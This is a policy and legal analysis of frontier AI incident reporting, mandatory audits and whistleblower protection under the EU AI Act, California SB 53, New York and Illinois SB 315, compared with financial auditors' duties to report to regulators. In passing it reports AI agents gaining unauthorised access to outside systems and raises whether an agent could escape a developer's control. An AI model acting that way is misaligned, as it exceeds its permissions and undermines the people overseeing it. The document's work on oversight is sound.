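The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the duties with fines. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mostly concerned other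 parts of the Act, particularly the timetable for high-risk AI systems.

Article 55 requires these developers to report serious incidents, and possible ways of correcting them, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, since there is no minimum of 50 casualties.

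The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does. A developer that signs the code promises to send a first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement, even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

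The code's category of cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face attack fits this category much better than it fits SB 53. A developer could object that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Act's duties are less certain when the model is unreleased.

A dangerous capability that has harmed no one is not a serious incident in the EU either, but the AI Office should still learn about it. Under the code, a developer must give the Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. In it, the developer explains why it thinks the risks are acceptable and documents its evaluations and safeguards. The developer may redact the Office's copy only where national security laws require it. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer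 may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

The Model Report must also include any available reports from independent outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. An auditor's NDA is not a good reason for a developer to withhold the auditor's report, because the auditor owes that confidentiality to the developer, which can waive it. A developer that declined to waive it would still have to document the results of its risk assessment.

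Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A developer that hasn't signed must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Commission can demand developers' documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance under Article 91. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in the American states.

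Article 91 applies to the developer, so the Commission can't use it to demand a report from an auditor. The Commission can ask the developer for everything its auditors have written about a model, but must first have some reason to ask.

### What governments may do with reports

California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its Public Records Act, which otherwise lets anyone request state documents. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. The main justification is that a report may describe a weakness that someone could exploit. But the exemptions also prevent journalists, and the auditors whose findings prompted a report, from using a records request to check whether the developer described those findings accurately.

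California's Office of Emergency Services and its attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Illinois has almost the same rule. New York's office may send incident reports to other governmental entities at its discretion, and the reports remain exempt from requests from the public even then.

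Internal-use summaries are harder to share. New York's office may pass them to other governmental entities, but the sharing provisions in California and Illinois mention only incident reports and reports from employees. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing because the summaries are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security. A state emergency office may have few people who can judge whether an AI agent could escape a developer's control, while federal agencies are more likely to have that expertise.

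None of the three laws requires the agency to warn other developers, or a company that a model has attacked. The public will mostly have to rely on annual reports that combine and anonymize information about incidents. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed report could identify one, so the agencies may have to keep the reports vague.

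Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect confidential information, particularly trade secrets and source code. They may still exchange information with one another and issue warnings. Article 78(5) also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have suitable confidentiality arrangements with them. Under such an arrangement, an American agency could learn more about an American model from the EU than from the US state where its developer is based.

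It is not publicly known whether any developer has filed a critical safety incident report in California. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Few known incidents qualify, which may explain why no reports are publicly known. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems, but according to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents. OpenAI did tell law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face attack, KQED reported.

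### Federal law and proposed changes

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and no federal proposal to require incident reports from frontier developers has become law. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their red-team tests, whether or not anyone had been harmed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

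Congress could replace the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one of the House bills would require incident reports and outside audits, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

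Under the state laws, a state can let developers comply with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois would also require the federal rule to include independent audits.

California may broaden its own law first. Recommendations in the governor's 2026 announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, include expanding incident reporting, requiring independent testing throughout a model's development and letting the state order an emergency shutdown. These changes need legislation to take effect. OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

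Arnold and Llerena would have developers report information that is likely to change how governments or the public understand the risks. They suggest including unexpected events, signs of advanced capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security, even before any harm occurs. Under that rule, the developer could have to report the biological finding itself. The rule would need a clear threshold, because developers run many tests and every new model is likely to be better than the last at something dangerous. One option is to require a report whenever a model reaches a threshold the developer has already set in its published framework.

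### The invented case

Assume that the developer in the invented case is large enough, and its model powerful enough, for all these laws to apply. It has no critical safety incident to report to California, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. The same would be true under New York's and Illinois's laws from January. The finding probably doesn't belong in an internal-use summary either, since the danger comes from future customers. When the company releases the model in two weeks, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the finding about the model's capability if the audit was part of its framework. It can't claim that the model lacks the capability, because its own safety staff accept that the model has it, but it can probably still call its safeguards adequate if it has reasonable grounds. If it has signed the EU's code, it must also give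 the AI Office a Model Report by the release, or an interim version if the Office allows. So the finding could reach a European regulator on release day without reaching any American agency. These laws don't require the auditor to tell anyone, and their reporting provisions don't free it from its NDA.

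## What must an auditor report under a mandatory audit?

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to report incidents and, from January 1, 2028, to hire an independent third-party auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor must write a report with prescribed contents. It delivers the report only to the developer, which must publish a redacted copy. SB 315 doesn't require the auditor to tell the state about anything it finds, and gives it no special right to do so.

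Some financial auditors, by contrast, must report to a regulator when a client won't act. Their rules are a useful guide to what a similar duty for AI auditors would need.

### Who audits, and what they check

The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The law passed by the Illinois General Assembly doesn't require the state to license auditors or approve the choice, but the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the results.

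The law doesn't define a financial interest. METR refuses payment but uses free model access, which may or may not count as one. Accenture and Anthropic are each investing heavily in their joint work, which looks more like a financial interest than an ordinary fee does. A developer may also rehire the same auditor every year, which gives an auditor that wants the next contract a reason to be lenient. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), few candidates may qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

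Illinois SB 315 limits the audit to Section 10, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident, only whether it followed the commitments in its own framework about handling them. Some law firms' accounts, including Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describe the audit as covering the whole Act.

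The auditor doesn't have to test any models either. It could read the developer's records and conclude that staff followed the framework, without forming its own view of how dangerous a model is. This kind of audit is better at catching failures of conduct, such as Anthropic's year without biological filters on its contractors' chats, than at discovering new capabilities. An auditor might still find evidence of a dangerous capability in the company's files, such as a test result that crossed one of the framework's thresholds but was ignored by managers.

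Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards for auditing financial statements, but frontier AI has no agreed equivalent.

### What the auditor sees and writes

The developer must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and impose confidentiality requirements to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

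These restrictions resemble those in voluntary contracts. The Act doesn't limit how long confidentiality may last, and it makes no exception for warning the state. A court would probably not enforce a term that stopped the auditor from writing the report the Act requires, but a term that stopped the auditor from showing the report to anyone except the developer would not conflict with the Act. An auditor that can't keep copies would also struggle to prove its case to a regulator later.

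The report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out its commitments;
- the names of the people involved in the audit;
- any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them;
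- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Legislators narrowed what the auditor must report while the bill was in the Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, would have made the auditor report "any identified instances of noncompliance". Eight days later, a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) replaced this with material deviations and moved the first audits from 2027 to 2028, but it also added the rules on competence and independence.

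The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit and doesn't require interim reports. An auditor that finds a serious breach in March could wait until December to deliver its report, and the developer would then have 30 days to publish it. An annual audit on that schedule can hold a company to account afterwards, but it isn't designed to stop a release.

### Does the state get the unredacted report?

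Law firms differ on whether the state receives the full audit report or a redacted copy. Cooley wrote that the developer must publish a redacted version and provide "the audit report" to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, which suggests that both get the full text. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described state officials receiving a copy on request, without mentioning redactions. Latham & Watkins and Wilson Sonsini (2026) wrote that the state gets a redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) found no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report.

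The last three firms are right. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a short summary and a redacted version, and send the agency and the attorney general "a copy of the redacted report". Both may also ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions", on the same grounds as for the public. Legislators considered giving them almost full access and decided against it. The May 11 amendment would have let them see the report on request with only the redactions that federal law required, but the second amendment removed that right.

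The Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests if the state has them, but this exemption doesn't oblige anyone to give them to the state. A developer might volunteer its report, or the attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit, where the developer would probably struggle to claim privilege over an audit that the law requires every year.

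California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring developers to show the attorney general the unredacted report on request.

The developer may redact the audit report only on the grounds that apply to its transparency reports, and must describe what it removed and why, as it must for those reports. The grounds do not include avoiding embarrassment, so a developer could not properly redact a finding that it had ignored its own framework. But the attorney general would have to judge the redactions mostly from the developer's description of them.

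The auditor knows what the developer removed, but it finishes its report before the developer makes the redactions, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to give an opinion on them. In its voluntary work, METR fills this gap with redaction summary statements. An Illinois auditor could negotiate for the right to publish a similar statement, and might succeed if it has few qualified competitors.

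The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed", plus five years. Wilson Sonsini takes this to mean the relevant model, but the literal wording could cover any frontier model the developer has in use. Either way, a court could compare the redacted and unredacted versions years later.

### Can the auditor go to the state?

SB 315 does not require the auditor to send its report to the state or to warn officials about a danger. The developer sends the report, and only the developer faces penalties. The auditor may report a critical safety incident through the channel open to any member of the public, but a breach of the framework does not by itself count as an incident, and neither does a dangerous capability that has harmed nobody.

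The Act doesn't expressly forbid an auditor from approaching the attorney general about other matters. Whether it may do so depends on its contract and general law, including the public-policy defence that courts sometimes accept. A mandatory auditor might have a somewhat better defence than a voluntary one, because the legislature required the audit in order to check the developer's compliance. The developer would reply that the legislature also authorised confidentiality requirements and chose to give the state a redacted report.

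### Outside evaluators under the EU's code

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), relies on outsiders to test models as well as to check paperwork. Under Appendix 3.5, a developer that signs the code must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. It is exempt if the model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the code, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

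These evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and good information security, and must agree to protect commercially confidential information. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. The developer may not store or analyse the prompts and answers from their tests without their permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

If an evaluator finds a dangerous capability, Appendix 3.5 gives it no right to publish the finding and no duty to contact the AI Office. The finding reaches the Office through the developer's Model Report. The public may see only a summary written by the developer.

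The code's terms are more favorable to evaluators after a model's release. Under Measure 3.5, developers must generally give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable versions on the market, the versions with the fewest safeguards and the models' chains of thought. Developers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, on certain conditions. For example, evaluators may not use their access to endanger the public or misuse confidential user data, and they must follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

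That procedure must not let the developer block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. This is much closer to a right to be notified than a right to approve. It also covers versions with few safeguards, whose results could be kept secret indefinitely under OpenAI's published Supplier terms. But a model could be in public use for six weeks before any warning is published.

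### When financial auditors must tell a regulator

Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, applies to the auditors of companies whose securities trade publicly. It requires them to escalate a suspected illegal act, meaning any breach of a law or of a rule with the force of law:

1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it might affect the company's financial statements.
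2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board or its audit committee knows.
3. The auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the financial statements, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit opinion or the auditor's resignation.
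4. The company has one business day after the board receives that report to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in time, it has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may also resign, but it must still send the report.

If the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so by the end of Wednesday. Private parties can't sue the auditor over the findings and conclusions in the report it sends, but the SEC can penalise an auditor that wilfully fails to send one.

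Auditors rarely reach the last steps. The US Government Accountability Office counted about thirty Section 10A reports to the SEC by 2003. Boards may usually correct the problem once they know the auditor will otherwise report it to the regulator. Auditors may also avoid concluding that all three conditions in the third step have been met. We can't tell from the count which explanation is right.

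Auditors of British banks, insurers and other regulated financial firms have a broader duty. Under regulations made in 2001, they must tell the firm's regulator if they reasonably believe that the firm may not survive as a going concern, or that it may have broken its regulatory requirements in a way that could matter significantly to the regulator. They don't have to give the board a chance to act first. An auditor that resigns or loses its appointment must notify the regulator and say whether the regulator should know of anything connected with its departure.

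The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 also lets these auditors volunteer other information that they reasonably believe is relevant to the regulator's work. An auditor that does so in good faith does not breach any duty to its client, including a contractual duty of confidentiality.

British bank auditors had a similar permission from 1987, but no duty to report until 1994. The government introduced the duty on the recommendation of Lord Justice Bingham's inquiry into the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which collapsed in 1991 after years of fraud. AI auditors also depend on their clients for future work, so they might not report a problem if they are only permitted to.

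In 2012 the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants proposed a profession-wide duty to report certain suspected illegal acts, but after objections it settled for a right to report. Under its standard on non-compliance with laws and regulations, in force since 2017, auditors must raise the matter with management and the board, judge whether their response is adequate, and then consider whether further action is needed in the public interest. Further action can include telling an appropriate authority, even if no law requires it.

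Under the standard, disclosure may be appropriate if, for example, a company is likely to sell products harmful to public health or safety. If the auditor believes that an imminent breach of the law would cause substantial harm to the public, it may report the breach to an authority immediately, after considering whether to speak to management first. This comes closest to the situation of an AI auditor who objects to a planned release.

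But the standard covers only accountants, and national law or professional rules may override it. For example, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants adopted its own version, which generally bars accountants from telling an authority without the client's consent unless the law requires it.

### What makes a reporting duty workable

The American and British duties specify when an auditor must report and to whom, and they give the auditor legal protection. The international standard is vaguer about when and to whom, and it can't guarantee legal protection. AI auditors have even less guidance and protection than the standard offers.

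| Rules | What triggers a report | Whom the auditor must or may tell | The auditor's protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A | A likely illegal act with a material effect on the accounts, which the company has not put right | The board, then the SEC if the company doesn't notify it | No private lawsuits over the report to the SEC |
| UK financial firms | Reasonable belief in a significant breach, or that the firm may fail | The firm's regulator | A good-faith report breaches no duty |
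| International ethics standard | Actual or suspected breach of law, with an inadequate response from the client | An authority that the accountant considers appropriate | No breach of the standard's own confidentiality rule, but national law may differ |
| SB 315 | Completion of the annual audit | The developer | None specific to auditors |
| EU code | None for a report to a regulator | The developer, and the public after release | After release, a promise not to retaliate for publication |

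A reporting trigger helps the auditor as well as the regulator. If the same duty binds every auditor, none can win clients by promising to keep quiet. A precise trigger also keeps auditors from reporting every minor concern to protect themselves.

Illegal acts trigger Section 10A's reporting duty, but that trigger would work less well for AI, because a dangerous capability may break no law. SB 315 partly solves this problem by legally requiring developers to comply with their frameworks. It already requires auditors to identify material deviations from those frameworks. Illinois could also require auditors to tell the attorney general about any deviation that the board fails to correct, and protect them from lawsuits over good-faith reports. Auditors would still have no duty to report a dangerous capability that the framework didn't anticipate.

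AI auditors have much less settled rules to apply than accountants, who can compare a company's treatment of revenue with a detailed standard. An AI auditor may have only a promise of "adequate" safeguards to check against. If an auditor raises a false alarm, the developer may delay a useful model for weeks. That risk is a good reason to copy the American rule of reporting to the board first, since directors may have evidence that staff didn't show the auditor. The board would need a short deadline, because models often come out within days or weeks of testing.

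### The proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*

The most detailed plan for an auditing profession comes from Brundage and colleagues, whose January 2026 paper has more than forty co-authors. They want auditors to examine whole companies, including internal use of models, information security and how managers make decisions about safety. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions:

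- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller assessment of the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

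The levels would help readers distinguish an audit based on a week of prompting a model from one based on months of work inside a company. But they measure the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the model. A thorough AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company is dangerous, and the developer could still advertise that it had undergone an AAL-2 audit, so reports would need to state the conclusion as prominently as the level.

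Brundage and colleagues propose standardised audit reports that give the audit's scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Auditors and companies could publish summaries or redacted versions while giving full reports to boards, executives and "in some cases, regulatory bodies". Sending the full report to the board would improve on SB 315, which doesn't require it. But the paper's summary doesn't specify when regulators should get the full report, or propose that the auditor send it if the company refuses, which is when a reporting duty would matter most.

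The paper also recommends that auditors attach conditions to their conclusions, and that a conclusion expire when its conditions no longer hold. For example, an auditor might conclude that a model is acceptable as long as a particular filter is running. If the developer turned off the filter, readers would know they could no longer rely on the audit. This would suit AI better than Illinois's annual report, but it would work only if the auditor could monitor the filter or the developer had to report changes to it.

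To prevent lax audits, Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The new body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They also call for disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. SB 315 bans financial interests and makes auditors disclose conflicts, but has none of the other safeguards.

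Oversight would not guarantee good audits. The accounting board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, although they deliberately choose many of the riskier ones. A new overseer for AI would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts as auditors and developers. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work and influence from a larger auditing industry. This is a reason to want the overseer to be independent of existing auditors too, though it doesn't refute the paper's arguments.

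The paper also recommends a safe harbour (legal protection) for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. The condition is sensible in principle, since a careless auditor could leak dangerous information or damage a company unfairly. But until the profession agrees on those practices, an auditor could not be confident of qualifying for the protection.

### Bills that could change the auditor's position

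We know of no current US bill that would give AI auditors a duty like the one in Section 10A. DLA Piper describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee independent verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire them for audits. Virginia's SB 384, which is already law, orders officials to study a similar system. As DLA Piper describes them, neither measure would require an auditor to tell the government about a danger. Licensing would give a regulator a convenient way to impose such a duty later, as a condition of the licence.

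Federal law could also override Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit begins. Wilson Sonsini thinks the requirement may make SB 315 more vulnerable to a federal challenge than California's or New York's laws, but considers it far from clear that the Trump administration will bring one.

### The invented case

The auditor in the invented case works under a voluntary contract in December 2026, so SB 315's audit rules don't apply. Even a mandatory auditor in 2028 would only have to tell the developer, in its final report, if it judged the safeguards to be a material deviation from the company's framework. The developer could release the model in two weeks, before it had to publish a redacted copy of the report. If the company has signed the EU's code, the audit may count as an independent external evaluation, but the auditor has no duty to contact the AI Office and no right under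 the code to publish before the release. Under a rule like Section 10A, the auditor could treat inadequate safeguards as a likely illegal act, because California requires the developer to follow its framework, and take the matter to the board. If the directors neither fixed the problem nor told the regulator, the auditor would have to tell the regulator two business days after reporting to the board, well before the release. No such rule exists for AI auditors. Even if one did, the auditor would first have to be confident that a breach was likely, and the company disputes that its safeguards are inadequate.

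## Who is protected when they disclose a finding without permission?

Whistleblower laws protect some people who report a danger when they have neither permission nor a duty to do so. Most of these laws stop an employer from punishing the person, and some also stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement or suing over the disclosure. American whistleblower laws mostly deal with firing, which is usually an employee's main worry. They help a developer's auditors much less, because an auditor has more reason to worry about being sued under its NDA or losing access to the developer's next model.

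### Covered employees in California

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code to protect covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for a protected disclosure. It also may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents one, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, so it cannot use an NDA to block a covered employee's protected disclosure.

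The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53's rules, for example by misleading the public about a model's risks, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk broadly means a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An employee who is wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable.

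The protection for reporting a danger matters most for a dangerous-capability finding because it applies even when nobody has broken the law. California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5, protects only reports of illegality. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the threshold for a catastrophe is so high and so hard to calculate that it may deter people from reporting. A biologist, for example, would have to estimate how many people might die in an attack that nobody has attempted. The threshold also excludes some very large dangers, such as a cyberattack in which a person directs the model throughout.

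It is also unclear who is covered. The wording could be read to include anyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. An engineer on another team who comes across an alarming test result can't be sure of being protected.

A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not to journalists, other developers or outside auditors. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports to any government agency, but only if the employee reasonably suspects a breach of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves employees' right to use Section 1102.5 to report violations of the Act (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*).

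An employee could make a fully protected report to an official who can't act on it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The state can fine the developer at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's other rules. A lawsuit by a well-paid researcher could cost the developer far more.

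Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the person reporting gets monthly updates and that officers and directors get quarterly summaries. A sympathetic employee could use this channel to get an auditor's finding to the board, but the developer can easily release the model before the next quarterly summary.

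Luskin (2025) welcomed the reporting channel and the duty to post notices of employees' rights, but her title, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, indicates that she found the law's protections inadequate overall.

### How contractors came out of the bill

The vetoed SB 1047 counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on the risks it covered. Early versions of SB 53 also protected contractors. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes made to address opposition concerns. The listed changes also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Several trade groups still opposed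 the bill after these changes.

It is reasonable to treat contractors differently, because developers use a lot of them, many stay only briefly, and some work for competitors. But the bill would not have let contractors publish anything. Its final form protects only disclosures to officials and people inside the company, who are unlikely to pass trade secrets to a rival. The exclusion also affects people whose job is to find dangers, because developers often hire contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation for making reports or taking part in government investigations.

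An auditor's employee could argue that SB 53 protects them, because it defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for" the relevant risks without specifying whose employee. A biologist employed by an auditor, for example, assesses those risks. If the definition includes the biologist, the developer may not make a contract that prevents the biologist from going to the attorney general. A court would probably reject this argument, because legislators deliberately removed contractors from the bill and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the provisions as protecting employees of frontier developers.

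A contractor who has worked full-time for one developer for years could instead argue that they are legally its employee. An independent auditor would be foolish to argue this, because it would be admitting that it isn't independent.

### Illinois, New York and Britain

Illinois's SB 315 also protects covered employees and requires internal reporting processes. Davis Wright Tremaine lists SB 315's enhanced internal reporting duties among the features that distinguish it from the California and New York laws. Employers must tell every employee about these rights through a posted notice or once a year in writing, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. A further change extends the state's general Whistleblower Act to good-faith disclosures of SB 315 violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. That Act already protects employees who report a substantial and specific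 danger to public health or safety, and it sets no minimum number of casualties.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which predates the state's regulation of frontier AI, is broader and covers former employees and individual independent contractors as well as current staff. They may report a practice of their employer that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. They must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, but not if the danger is imminent and serious. The remedies include reinstatement, back pay and, for wilful retaliation, punitive damages.

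A freelance red-teamer whom a developer hires directly would therefore have protection in New York that they would lack in California. An auditing non-profit would not have it, because section 740 covers only contractors who are natural persons and have no employees of their own. The law protects the non-profit's staff only when they report on their own employer's practices, not when they report on another organization's dangerous model.

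Since 1999, Britain, where Apollo Research began, has protected workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if the danger doesn't come from their own employer. An agreement between worker and employer can't remove this protection, but the law doesn't cancel an NDA between the employer and a developer.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is much broader. It protects people who learn of a breach of certain EU laws through their work, including self-employed people, volunteers, former staff and anyone working under the supervision of a company's contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. A biologist working for an auditor fits that description. From August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the AI Office opened a tool for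 secure reports in late 2025.

The biologist could report to the developer, to a national authority or to the AI Office, in any order. The directive sets stricter conditions for going public. The person must first have reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action in time, which usually means within three months and sometimes six. A person can skip that step if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that an authority is unlikely to deal with it effectively, or that reporting to one would risk retaliation. If a model that could help make a biological weapon was about to go on sale, the biologist would have a good argument for imminent danger.

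Someone who meets these conditions does not violate any restriction on disclosure and incurs no liability for the report, provided they reasonably believed the report was necessary to reveal the breach. An NDA can't waive this protection. The necessity requirement also limits how much they can disclose. An auditor's employee might need to reveal that a model passed a dangerous threshold, but would rarely need to publish the prompts.

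The directive protects individuals who report, so an auditing organisation can't itself be a whistleblower. But some of the protection extends to legal entities that the whistleblower works for, and the prohibited retaliation includes blacklisting and cancelling a contract for services early. No American law discussed here gives an auditor comparable protection.

The directive has two serious limits. First, the report must concern a breach of EU law that has happened or is very likely to happen. A dangerous capability isn't enough unless the developer is also failing in some duty, such as assessing the risk properly. Second, the directive works through the national laws of member states. If an American developer sued an American auditor in California over a contract governed by Californian law, the court would have little reason to apply the directive. It is therefore most useful to auditors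 whose staff and contracts are in Europe.

### Federal law on trade secrets and securities

Two federal rules protect auditors' employees as well as developers'. The first is in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). An individual can't be liable under any federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements, including those with individual contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from the person who signed the agreement in a federal trade-secret case.

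The immunity covers trade-secret claims but not claims for breach of contract, which an auditor under an NDA should expect first. It also requires a suspected violation of law and applies only to an "individual". In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court read that word in another statute to mean a human being, so the auditing organisation may have no immunity even if its biologist does.

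The second rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, forbids anyone to impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission's staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule is not limited to employers, and in 2024 JPMorgan's brokerage arm paid $18 million over agreements with clients. A developer therefore could not lawfully use its NDA to stop an auditor's employee from telling the Commission that the developer had misled investors about a model.

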